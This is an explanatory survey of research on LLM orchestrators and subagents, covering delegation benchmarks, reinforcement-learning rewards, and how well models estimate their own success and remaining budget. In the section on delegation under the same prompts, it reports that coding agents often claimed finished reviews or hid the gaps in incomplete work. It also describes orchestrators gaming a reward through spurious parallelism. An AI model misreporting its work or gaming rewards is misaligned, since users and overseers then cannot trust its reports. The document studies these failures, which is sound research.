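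### Anthropic's research system in 2025

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which an orchestrator, called the lead agent, directs subagents that search in parallel. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's internal test of research questions. One task was to find all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead agent found them by dividing the work among subagents, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

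The gain came with much higher token use. Anthropic's single agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as one agent. Anthropic also found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores on BrowseComp, an OpenAI test whose answers are hard to find on the web. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the team's advantage came largely from searching and reading more, and less from dividing the work cleverly.

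Early versions of the lead agent judged the amount of work badly. Some started 50 subagents for a simple query or kept searching for sources that didn't exist. Anthropic's engineers responded by writing rules into the prompt:

- Finding a simple fact takes one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls.
- A direct comparison might take two to four subagents making 10 to 15 calls each.
- Complex research might take more than ten subagents with clearly divided responsibilities.

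The lead agent also needed help instructing subagents. When it wrote only a short phrase such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The engineers taught it to give each subagent an objective, an output format, suggested tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

Under these rules, people had decided roughly how many agents each kind of question should get, and the model decided which kind it was facing. The rules helped without the harness having to enforce them. The system's success is therefore better evidence that models organise agents well with human guidance on team size than that they do so when choosing freely.

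### Training an orchestrator with rewards

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tried to train this judgement into the model itself. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), its Kimi Team describes a method called parallel-agent reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a scoring system rates each attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. Each attempt has four steps:

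1. The orchestrator receives a task, ordinary tools such as web search, and a tool for creating subagents.
2. At each stage, it either uses an ordinary tool or creates a group of subagents that work in parallel.
3. The subagents, which run on a fixed earlier version of the model, return their results to the orchestrator.
4. The scoring system rates the attempt, and training changes only the orchestrator.

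The subagents are "frozen", meaning they don't learn, because it is hard to tell which agent caused an error. If the comparison of the twenty laws is wrong, the orchestrator may have divided the work badly, or a subagent may have misread a law. A single score for the whole attempt doesn't show which happened. Freezing the subagents makes their errors part of the orchestrator's environment, like poor results from a search engine.

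The score has three parts:

$$r_{\text{PARL}} = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The last part, *r*<sub>perf</sub>, measures the quality of the final result. An orchestrator trained on this alone can end up doing everything itself, which the Kimi Team calls serial collapse. To prevent that, *r*<sub>parallel</sub> rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents.

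That reward can cause the opposite failure, in which the orchestrator collects it by creating many subagents without meaningfully dividing the task. The Kimi Team calls this spurious parallelism. To discourage it, *r*<sub>finish</sub> rewards the orchestrator for subtasks that the subagents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end only the result counts.

The training tasks also encouraged delegation. The Kimi Team wrote tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its step limit, such as searching many independent sources or downloading many files. The prompts didn't include an instruction to delegate, but delegating was usually the way to succeed. Such tasks give the orchestrator less practice at recognising when one agent should do a job alone, a judgement that Anthropic's early lead agents lacked.

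### Counting critical steps

The Kimi Team limited each attempt by its critical steps, a measure of how long the work takes when some of it happens in parallel. A stage costs the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent in that stage. For an attempt with *T* stages, the total is

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(m_t + \max_i s_{t,i}\bigr)$$

Here *m*<sub>*t*</sub> is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage *t*, usually one, and *s*<sub>*t*,*i*</sub> is the number subagent *i* takes in that stage.

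Suppose reading each of the twenty laws takes six steps, while starting a group of subagents and writing the comparison take one step each.

| Arrangement | Critical steps | Total steps |
| :- | :- | :- |
| One agent reads all twenty laws | 120 + 1 = 121 | 121 |
| Four subagents read five laws each | 1 + 30 + 1 = 32 | 122 |
| One subagent reads eleven laws and three read three each | 1 + 66 + 1 = 68 | 122 |
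| Eight subagents, with two reading each group of five laws | 1 + 30 + 1 = 32 | 242 |
| Twenty subagents read one law each | 1 + 6 + 1 = 8 | 122 |

An uneven division more than doubles the critical steps, so the measure rewards an orchestrator for balancing the work. It neither rewards nor penalises extra subagents that repeat other subagents' reading, even though they nearly double the total number of steps. The measure therefore treats teams of four and eight subagents as equal, although someone who pays by the token would prefer four. An orchestrator trained on critical steps learns to save time but may still spend money on unnecessary subagents.

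### What the trained orchestrator achieved

The Kimi Team compared its trained swarm with the same model working alone on three sets of tasks. In one of them, WideSearch, an agent fills in large tables with information from the web. The score combines the share of required items the agent finds with the share of its answers that are right.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 alone | Kimi K2.5 with subagents |
| :- | :- | :- |
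| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own swarm tasks | 41.6 | 58.3 |

The gain of 17.8 points on BrowseComp overstates the value of the subagents, because the single agent could not clear its context window. When it could discard old material, it scored 74.9, which leaves a gain of 3.5 points from subagents. The gain was 16.7 points on the company's own tasks, but the Kimi Team designed those tasks to reward dividing the work.

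The evidence that the swarm is faster is stronger. On WideSearch, it needed a third of the single agent's time to reach the lowest target score and less than a quarter to reach the highest. However, the swarm also had more steps available. According to the notes to Kimi's announcement of the model, the orchestrator could take up to 15 steps on BrowseComp and each subagent up to 100, so every additional subagent raised the total.

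The product can run up to 100 subagents, and its successor, Kimi K2.6, up to 300. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) treats these as company-reported figures that outsiders haven't reproduced. In a collection of 84 works, Zhang found Kimi to be the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator, but no reinforcement-learning method for teaching a team when to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic have documented how their coding agents delegate, but not whether the companies train models to coordinate other agents.

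### Ten orchestrators on the same tasks

Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, compared ten models as orchestrators in the same harness. Their benchmark has eight tasks with 50 examples each, 400 in all, chosen to test three skills:

- To test dividing work, the orchestrator must find and download the right files among near-identical decoys, answer questions about more than 24 documents, or solve hard mathematics problems.
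- To test assigning work, it must review a research paper from several perspectives, trace the cause of a software failure, or direct a treasure hunt on a hidden map. In the treasure hunt, fast scouts open chests and slow carriers bring them home.
- To test combining results, it must produce a long survey article from several papers, or fill in a table with information from the web.

The orchestrator chose each subagent's model from a pool of six, using a short description of each model. The table shows each orchestrator's average score over all eight tasks and its scores on three of them, all out of 100.

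| Orchestrator | Average | File download | Treasure hunt | Web table |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 87.8 | 10.3 | 38.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.5 | 61.5 | 2.4 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.6 | 67.1 | 0.8 | 35.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40.4 | 79.5 | 1.1 | 30.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 40.3 | 71.4 | 0.0 | 29.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38.6 | 55.9 | 6.3 | 29.6 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 35.3 | 50.8 | 8.0 | 29.9 |
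| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.1 | 34.3 | 6.0 | 19.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 8.3 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 25.2 | 21.7 | 0.0 | 11.3 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 led on six of the eight tasks, but even the best orchestrator earned about a tenth of the available points in the treasure hunt and in tracing software failures. When Gao and colleagues repeated some settings five times, scores varied by only about one point, so the larger gaps in the table are unlikely to be due to chance.

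Kimi K2.5 came ninth, although it is the only model in the table with well-documented training as an orchestrator. It scored 12.1 on the web-table task, which Gao and colleagues built from the WideSearch collection, while Moonshot's swarm scored 79.0 on WideSearch. Different test conditions must explain part of the gap, since GPT-5.4 scored only 38.7 on the web-table task. In Moonshot's tests, Kimi K2.5 could use tools itself and directed subagents based on the same model. In SwarmBench, it could not use tools and had to choose among unfamiliar models. Training to organise one kind of team may not carry over to another.

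SwarmBench also doesn't test whether a model can tell when it needs a team, which is the decision that matters most to a user with an ordinary task. Gao and colleagues barred the orchestrators from using tools or answering on their own, and hid part of each task from them, to keep the models' own knowledge from affecting the results. The orchestrators therefore had to delegate, and their scores show how well they ran a team.

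The scores also don't show how much a strong model gains from having a team, because Gao and colleagues didn't test GPT-5.4 alone. They did run the six subagent models on their own, and the best of these, GPT-5 mini, averaged 24.4, less than half of GPT-5.4's score with a team. But GPT-5.4 is a more capable model, so the team may not explain the whole gap.

Only Claude Haiku 4.5 worked both alone, where it averaged 23.8, and as an orchestrator, where it averaged 33.1. Orchestrating improved its scores on six tasks but lowered them on downloading files and tracing software failures. Even this comparison isn't quite like for like, because Haiku's team could include other models that are better at some tasks.

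### Parallel agents and time saved

A model that runs many agents at once doesn't necessarily finish sooner. Gao and colleagues recorded the average number of subagents running while at least one was active. They also calculated the parallelism gain, which is the combined time of all model and tool calls divided by the actual duration of the run.

Suppose four subagents work in parallel for ten minutes, and the orchestrator then spends twenty minutes combining their reports. The average number of subagents is four, but 60 minutes of work takes 30 minutes, so the gain is only (40 + 20) / 30 = 2. Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running but gained no more than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash gained the most with a moderate number. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the orchestrator avoids waiting and repeated work.

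However, their measure can hide repeated work. If two of the four subagents repeated what the other two were doing, the gain would still be 2, although a team of two would have finished just as soon. Moonshot's measure of the time needed to reach a given score avoids this problem, because repeated work doesn't raise the score. For whoever sets a cap, this means a lower limit on simultaneous agents need not make the work much slower.

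### Combining reports

Gao and colleagues also had a language model grade how each orchestrator divided the task, assigned the parts and combined the results. Combining received the lowest marks overall, and weaker models lost the most marks there. To score well, an orchestrator had to compare its subagents' reports, resolve disagreements between them and change course when they contradicted its first guess. In the twenty-laws example, an orchestrator should notice when combining the results that one report relies on a newspaper summary.

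To check the model's grades, a person marked 50 runs of each task. The two sets of marks had correlations of 0.68 to 0.79, so the model ranked runs much as the person did. It may still have graded some of the three skills more strictly than others, which could skew the comparison between them. But the finding fits how these systems work, since an orchestrator has to combine reports without seeing the work behind them.

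### Delegation under the same prompts

The best evidence on whether models choose to delegate comes from a study of whether coding agents report their work truthfully, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave twelve models five large review jobs, such as checking 240 files of mathematical proofs or auditing a billing service's code. The prompts neither asked for subagents nor ruled them out. All the files in each job would have fit into one context window, at least for the eight commercial models, so lack of space did not force those models to use subagents.

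| Model | Harness | Runs with delegation |
| :- | :- | :- |
| GLM-5.3 | Claude Code | 74 of 100 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Claude Code | 74 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 61 of 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Code | 53 of 100 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Claude Code | 45 of 100 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 44 of 100 |
| Grok-4.6 | Grok Build | 5 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 0 of 100 |
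| GPT-5.6 (three versions) | Codex | 0 of 300 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Antigravity | 0 of 40 |

These rates are not reliable evidence of the models' own preferences, because the vendor's instructions may have determined whether a model delegated. Smyth and colleagues cite a user's report that Claude Code includes an instruction for Opus 5, and no other model, not to create subagents unless the user requests it. The GPT-5.6 models ran in Codex, which, according to Vaughan, delegates by default only when the user asks. Six models in the table ran in Claude Code and delegated in 44% to 74% of runs. Comparing their rates is fairer, but Claude Code can still give different models different instructions.

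In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues decided for six of the models whether to use subagents. They required subagents in half of each model's runs and forbade them in the other half, for 1,200 runs in all. Each job contained planted defects, such as code that stores full payment-card numbers. The table gives averages over the six models.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
| :- | :- | :- |
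| Files at least partly read | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |

Every model read more and reported more defects when it had to delegate. Opus 5, which never delegated under the neutral prompts, reported 95.7% of the defects when it had to, up from 69.7%. On these jobs, an instruction to always delegate would probably have served users better than leaving the choice to the model and its vendor's settings.

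Some of the benefit may come from being given any instruction about how to work. Under the neutral prompts, Opus 5 opened every file in 39 of 100 runs. When told to do all the work itself, it opened every file in 72 of 100. It used no subagents in either case, so an agent working alone could evidently have read more than it usually did. Subagents may help partly because an agent with forty files to read is less likely to stop early than one with two hundred.

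When orchestrators were required to use subagents, they left fewer reviews incomplete but were less likely to tell users about the gaps. The number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews in which the orchestrator claimed to have finished or didn't mention the gap rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Users still received fewer misleading reports in total.

### Learning from recorded runs

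*SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave Tongyi DeepResearch, a small open model for web research, a tool for creating agents and instructions that encouraged delegation. The model never used the tool.

DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger model, was more responsive. On 200 BrowseComp questions, it scored 47.7 without subagents and 50.0 with the subagent tool and only a description of how to call it. With the full instructions, it scored 57.7 and delegated much more often. Those instructions tell the orchestrator to hand over long searches but decide for itself where the research should go. In each brief, it must explain why the subtask matters, what it already knows and which leads it has ruled out. Subagents have to cite a source for every important finding so that the orchestrator can check it.

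Lan and colleagues then recorded models working under these instructions, kept the runs that ended in correct answers and trained the small model to imitate them. In some recordings, a strong orchestrator worked with weaker subagents, which forced it to check their results more carefully. The trained model scored 68.1 on the full BrowseComp test, up from 43.4. On that test, more than 70% of its orchestrator's tool calls created subagents. The orchestrator also often opened the web pages its subagents had cited, which suggests it had learned to check their work as well as delegate.

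Filtering by correct answers can keep runs that used more subagents than they needed, and a model that imitates those runs may learn to do the same. Lan and colleagues removed some wasteful runs, such as those with repeated identical tool calls, but a correct answer alone doesn't show that the team was the right size.

Gao and colleagues tried an approach that leaves the model unchanged. They had a language model condense past SwarmBench runs into notes on workflows, practical tips and the strengths of each subagent model, which they put in the orchestrator's context window. With the notes, GPT-5.4 scored 0.3 to 6.5 points higher on all four tasks they tested. The notes on subagent models helped most. Some of the gain may reflect familiarity with the benchmark's tasks, because the notes came from runs on the same benchmark.

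These results support the weaker version of Ou's premise about prediction, in which nobody can foresee the best structure for one task but records help over many similar tasks. Notes from earlier web-table tasks raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score on that task from 19.1 to 23.6, but notes from a different task, reading many documents, lowered it to 11.4. An outside mechanism that chose structures from its records would face the same risk if it misjudged which past tasks resembled the new one.

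### What would extra tokens buy on their own?

A team that uses four times as many tokens might do better simply because it makes more attempts. To test this, Gao and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a budget equal to the average cost of a team run and let it think, criticise and revise alone until it had spent the money. On writing long survey articles, it scored 26.2 in an ordinary solo run, 31.3 with the larger budget and 40.5 as the orchestrator of a team. The larger budget therefore accounts for about a third of the team's improvement over the ordinary solo run. At equal cost, the team also did better at reading many documents and filling in web tables, but not at tracing software failures.

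Some of the rest came from using several different models. Gao and colleagues also had the six subagent models answer separately, without an orchestrator to divide the work, and chose among their answers by vote.

| Task | GPT-5 mini alone | Vote among six models | GPT-5.4 creating subagents one at a time | GPT-5.4 creating subagents in parallel |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Reading many documents | 18.2 | 34.9 | 36.0 | 48.8 |
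| Tracing software failures | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10.7 | 10.0 |
| Writing long articles | 33.4 | 36.8 | 43.6 | 48.2 |
| Filling in web tables | 6.3 | 26.7 | 38.6 | 38.7 |

Voting over extra attempts produced more than half of the gain from GPT-5 mini to GPT-5.4's parallel team on reading documents and filling in web tables, but none of it on tracing software failures. The remaining gain can't all be credited to good organisation, because GPT-5.4, which led the teams, is also a stronger model than GPT-5 mini.

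On two of the four tasks, running subagents in parallel gave almost no better results than running them one at a time in AOrchestra, a separate system that also lets the model create subagents as it goes. On those tasks, a user who isn't in a hurry could let an orchestrator create subagents one by one and lose little quality. A person could then review each new agent before it starts, which is hard to do when dozens start together.

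Learning to divide a question into parts also made Lan and colleagues' model better at working through the parts alone. Without the delegation tool, the trained model scored 52.0 on 200 BrowseComp questions, compared with 43.5 for the original model under the same conditions. Roughly a third of its total improvement therefore didn't depend on creating agents, although the full score comes from a larger set of questions.

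Models can also reach such scores without creating other agents. MiroThinker-1.7-mini, which is the same size as the trained orchestrator and which Lan and colleagues group with simpler methods of managing context, scored 67.9 on BrowseComp, compared with the orchestrator's 68.1. A developer whose main problem is a full context window may not need to let a model create other agents if the model manages its own window well.

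## Can an agent judge when a task is beyond it?

Whether a subagent is worth creating depends on what would happen without it. Suppose one of the agents reading data-protection laws has a 40% chance of getting its five laws right alone and a 70% chance with a helper. If a correct result is worth $10 and a helper costs $2, the helper adds 0.3 × $10 = $3 and is worth creating. In general, an agent should create a helper when

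$$(q - p)\,V > c$$

*p* is the agent's chance of succeeding alone, *q* is its chance with a helper, *V* is the value of success and *c* is the cost of the helper. To apply this rule, an agent has to estimate its own chances and how much work remains, and notice when its context window is too full to do that work well.

Models are mostly bad at judging whether a task is beyond them. They predict far higher success rates than they achieve, and they underestimate how much work is left. This supports Ou's premise that agents are overconfident, but it doesn't show whether they create too many subagents or too few.

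To measure how well an agent's estimates of success separate the tasks it can do from those it can't, researchers pair completed tasks with failed ones and calculate how often the completed task had the higher estimate. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. For delegation, this score matters more than the average error of the estimates, because an agent needs to know which tasks to hand over.

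### Estimates before the work starts

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran three experiments in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* In the simplest, they asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate, even though the prompt warned that a wrong prediction could lead to a very serious mistake. Most models were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Larger and newer models were generally no better at this, although overconfidence fell steadily from the weakest Claude model to the strongest.

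Barkan and colleagues had to switch off the models' hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved a short task before giving its "advance" estimate. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* by using longer tasks. They took 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software repairs that change, on average, 107 lines across four files. For each task, a second agent running on the same model explored the code without changing or running anything and estimated the chance that the first agent would succeed. Other agents gave estimates after the work was done.

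| Model | Actual success | Estimate before the work | Estimate after reviewing the result | Estimate after looking for bugs |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The advance estimates had sorting scores of 0.62 for GPT, 0.64 for Claude and 0.53 for Gemini. With only 100 tasks, even the best score is hard to distinguish from guessing. Gemini's estimates averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rate one task as harder than another.

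A second agent made the estimates, so they also suggest how well an orchestrator or supervisor could judge a task. Having another agent on the same model judge in place of the working agent doesn't remove the overconfidence. Asking several models may not help either. Before the work started, all three models made the same pass-or-fail prediction for 87% of the jobs, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

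### Estimates during and after the work

In another experiment by Barkan and colleagues, ten models attempted 499 software repairs, with up to 70 tool calls for each, and estimated their chance of success after every call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, although the researchers had expected agents to become more realistic as they ran into difficulties. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence in repairs they went on to complete, but they also slowly gained confidence in repairs they went on to fail. Their estimates were therefore best at separating successes from failures early in the run. Models with hidden reasoning switched on did no better than the others.

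Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend, but it was no more useful. Their second agent read the record of the work at the 25%, 50% and 75% points and estimated the chance of success each time. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, below its actual success rate. GPT's fell from 67% to 47% and Gemini's from 87% to 67%. But the estimates fell about as much on successful runs as on failed ones, and Claude's fell slightly further on the successful ones. A rule that stopped any run when confidence dropped would therefore have ended successful runs as well as failing ones.

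The two experiments differ in their models, their tasks and who gave the estimate, so it is unclear why confidence rose in one and fell in the other. The change was not a reliable sign of failure in either experiment.

Reviewing finished work didn't help much either. After seeing the completed repair, the second agent was slightly worse at telling successes from failures than it had been before the work began. This was true for all three models, though the differences are small enough to be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible result distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, an agent estimated a 45% chance that a repair to a web browser would succeed, because it would require the exact name of a setting defined in other software. After reading a tidy-looking repair, the reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82%, but the repair failed. An orchestrator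 faces much the same problem when it reads a subagent's polished report.

### How much work is left?

An agent may also need help because it is about to run out of tokens. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can predict this, using five models and four kinds of work: the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, questions that require several web searches, software repairs, and a simulated business that has to manage money, time and warehouse space.

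The method has three steps:

1. The model does the task without a budget limit, and the researchers record the whole run.
2. They replay the recording up to a given turn and tell the model what it has used so far.
3. They ask how much more it will need. The model answers with a range, or with "impossible" if it expects not to finish within the budget.

They repeat this for every turn except the last. The questions come after the run, so answering them doesn't use up the budget or change how the model does the task.

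A good range has to contain the true figure and also be narrow. If the model's range runs from *L* to *H* and the run actually needed *R* more, the score is

$$S = \begin{cases} \max\left(0,\; 1 - \dfrac{H-L}{R}\right) & \text{if } L \le R \le H \\[6pt] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a subagent has read two of its five laws and will in fact need another 100,000 tokens to finish.

| Answer | Contains 100,000? | Width | Score |
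| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 90,000 to 120,000 | Yes | 30,000 | 0.7 |
| 60,000 to 140,000 | Yes | 80,000 | 0.2 |
| 40,000 to 160,000 | Yes | 120,000 | 0 |
| 70,000 to 95,000 | No | 25,000 | 0 |
| "Impossible" | – | – | 0 |

The score applies only to runs that succeeded, so an agent gets no credit for answering "impossible". The score is also the same for a near miss as for a large one, and for a range that is too low as for one that is too high. A range that is too low is worse for someone managing a budget, because the subagent runs out of tokens before it reports.

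Lin and colleagues counted underestimates and overestimates of the remaining budget separately. In all twenty combinations of model and task, models underestimated it more often than they overestimated it. Weaker models were more optimistic than stronger ones on the same kind of task.

Even so, a model's skill at a task was a poor guide to how well it budgeted for it. On software repairs, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate, at 71.9%, but its ranges contained the true figure only 30.3% of the time. GPT-5.2 Instant completed 57.8% of the repairs, and its ranges were right 44.3% of the time. Lin and colleagues put the correlation between skill and budget judgement at about 0.35, although they use the figure for the accuracy of ranges in one place and for predictions of success in another. At that level, skill accounts for about an eighth of the variation in judgement. A developer who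 picks the most capable model as orchestrator therefore can't assume that it will also budget well.

The models were also slow to recognise failure. On runs that eventually failed, more than 70% of their answers were still "feasible" after they had used 60% of the budget. That share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. By then, an agent may have too few tokens left to use a helper. An agent with a budget of 200,000 tokens that recognises the problem after using 160,000 has 40,000 left, enough for a helper to read one of the twenty laws and do little else.

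This fits Ou's premise that agents don't notice their own overload, but none of these experiments tested it directly by varying how full the context window was and checking whether the model noticed. The puzzle and search tasks were small, with budgets of 2,500 and 3,500 tokens, so the software repairs are a better guide to the long jobs people usually want subagents for.

### Do agents act on their estimates?

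A bad estimate does harm only if the agent acts on it. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models a series of nine contracts, each for one programming task. A correct solution earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. Models could decline any contract and were told the outcome of each one they accepted. Half the tasks were solvable, so accepting everything or declining everything would earn nothing on average, while perfect judgement would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

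After its losses, Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits had risen. GPT-4.1 received similar feedback but kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before, and it made roughly zero profit. Sonnet improved mainly by being more cautious. It didn't get better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, and its stated chances of success fell much less than the number of contracts it accepted.

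Nearly all the models' decisions were consistent with their own estimates. Each model accepted contracts when its confidence was above a certain level and declined them when it was below. The models lost money because their estimates were too high. If the same is true of creating subagents, better estimates should lead to better decisions.

That condition is doubtful. Declining a contract is a little like handing a task to a helper, but declining was free, whereas a helper uses tokens and may fail too. The tasks were also unusually clear-cut, because Barkan and colleagues chose ones that the original models had either all solved or all failed. The prompt told the models to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence, which an ordinary prompt wouldn't do.

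### Stopping when the model says "impossible"

Poor estimates can still be useful. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the harness had stopped each run the first time the model answered "impossible".

| Model | Failed runs stopped early | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms on successful runs |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 124 of 215 | 64.1% | 6.6% of answers |
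| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 123 of 221 | 55.7% | 2.8% of answers |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 101 of 183 | 49.6% | 3.3% of answers |
| Qwen3-235B | 140 of 306 | 38.8% | 4.9% of answers |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62 of 169 | 28.2% | 2.2% of answers |

The rule would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A model that completes 60 tasks out of 100 would instead complete 56 to 58, and waste far fewer tokens on the rest. Most of the savings came from the software repairs and the simulated business. The search-question runs were so short that there was almost nothing to save.

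The rule can produce these savings even though models were found to recognise failure late, probably in part because it acts on a single warning. A model that answers "impossible" once and "feasible" at the next five turns still looks optimistic on average, but the harness would already have stopped it. The savings don't count the tokens needed to ask the question at every turn, so a live system would save less.

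Unlike Ou's plan, this arrangement gives the agent's own judgement a defined role. The model provides a warning, and a fixed rule outside the model determines the response. The harness could respond by starting a helper instead of ending the run, but Lin and colleagues tested only stopping.

### Can the estimates be improved?

Training can improve these judgments, but the gains have been uneven. Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the box-pushing puzzle, using examples with the right answers. Its accuracy at predicting whether a puzzle could be finished within the budget rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Half of the test cases were feasible, so guessing would have scored about 50%, and before training the model had probably often failed to give a usable answer. Lin and colleagues conclude that it already had most of the ability and needed to learn how to express it.

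Estimating the remaining budget was harder. The share of ranges that contained the true figure rose from 10.5% to 47% after the model was also rewarded for narrow, correct ranges. Training it to give much wider ranges raised the share above 90%, but the midpoint was then typically off by 170%. Reward training without the worked examples failed completely. For example, the model learned to answer "impossible" every time.

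The same method did better than 47% on some other kinds of work, reaching 56.7% on search questions and 78.5% on costs in the simulated business. But the trained model produced no usable ranges on software repairs, and models trained on one task kept only 17% to 36% of their score on another. A company would probably need to train its agents separately for each kind of work, with many recorded runs of each.

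A cheaper approach is to tell the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate. When Kaddour and colleagues tried this, all three models came closer to the truth but were still at least 20 points too optimistic. In one case where the repair failed, an ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer traced the new data, found that a later step dropped it, and gave the repair a 25% chance. This kind of review cost 52 cents per job instead of 23.

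The improvement could mean that the reviewer had detected the bad repairs, or that it had just lowered every estimate. GPT had just lowered every estimate, since its estimates for good and bad repairs fell by almost the same amount. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for bad repairs than for good ones, which suggests that they did detect bad repairs, but there were too few jobs to be sure.

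If an agent is too optimistic by a steady amount, ordinary software can correct its estimates. A method called Platt scaling fits a curve to past estimates and results, then uses it to adjust new estimates. For GPT's reviews, it cut the average gap between estimated and actual success rates from 42 points to 1, a much larger reduction than looking for bugs achieved. This matches the case in the theory of delegation where an outsider knows that the agent always asks for two helpers too many and subtracts two.

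But this kind of correction can't add information that the original estimates lack. Before starting, Gemini gave nearly every job a 99% chance of success. Software could convert each 99% to 22%, which would be right on average but useless for deciding which jobs need help. GPT's reviews were only slightly more informative, so most of its corrected estimates must be close to its average success rate of 35%.

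### Too few subagents or too many?

The rule at the start of this section shows when overconfidence leads to too few subagents and when it leads to too many. If an agent overestimates its own chances by *a* and its chances with a helper by *b*, the benefit it expects from the helper is

$$(q - p) + (b - a)$$

If the agent with a 40% chance of success alone and 70% with a helper overrates only itself, by 30 points, it sees no benefit in a helper and carries on alone. If it overrates both options by 20 points, the errors cancel and it makes the right choice. If the true chances are instead 60% alone and 65% with a helper, an agent that thinks the helper would raise its chances to 90% will spend $2 on a benefit worth 50 cents. The agent's choice is skewed toward whichever option it overrates more. Optimism about budgets can also skew the choice either way. An agent that underestimates its remaining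 work will think it can manage alone, while one that underestimates how much of the budget a helper will use may create too many helpers.

A little evidence suggests that models can compare two options even when they greatly overestimate both. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini review their own and each other's repairs on 25 jobs. On average, GPT gave its own repairs a 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both rated GPT's repairs higher, and GPT succeeded more often on the full set of jobs (35% against 22%). A sample of 25 jobs provides only a hint, but when a model is choosing whether to do a task or pass it to another model, the comparison matters more than the exact figures.

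Some systems require agents to make this comparison. *DecisionBench* (2026), a test of delegation in long tasks, instructs a model to delegate when another model has a "materially higher" pass rate at the skill in question. In some versions of the test, the model receives a list of the other ten models' strengths and weaknesses, including measured pass rates. This information could reduce its errors in judging the other models, but its judgement of its own ability still matters.

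Models that are free to delegate make both kinds of error. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 166 office tasks, such as managing courses or analysing sales. Annotators had decided beforehand that 89 warranted subagents and 77 didn't.

| Model | Delegated when subagents were warranted | Delegated when they weren't |
| :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 92.2% | 93.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 91.1% | 64.9% |
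| Qwen3.8-Max | 84.3% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.2% | 57.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73.1% | 50.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.7% | 29.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 49.5% | 16.8% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 20.3% | 9.0% |

In the table, models that delegate more on tasks that warrant help also delegate more on tasks that don't, so they differ mainly in how readily they delegate. GPT-5.6-Sol created subagents for almost every task and didn't distinguish between the two groups. MiniMax-M3 didn't delegate about four-fifths of the tasks that warranted help. A cap on the number of agents might limit GPT-5.6-Sol's excess delegation, which would multiply if its subagents could create their own subagents, but it wouldn't help MiniMax-M3 delegate when it should.

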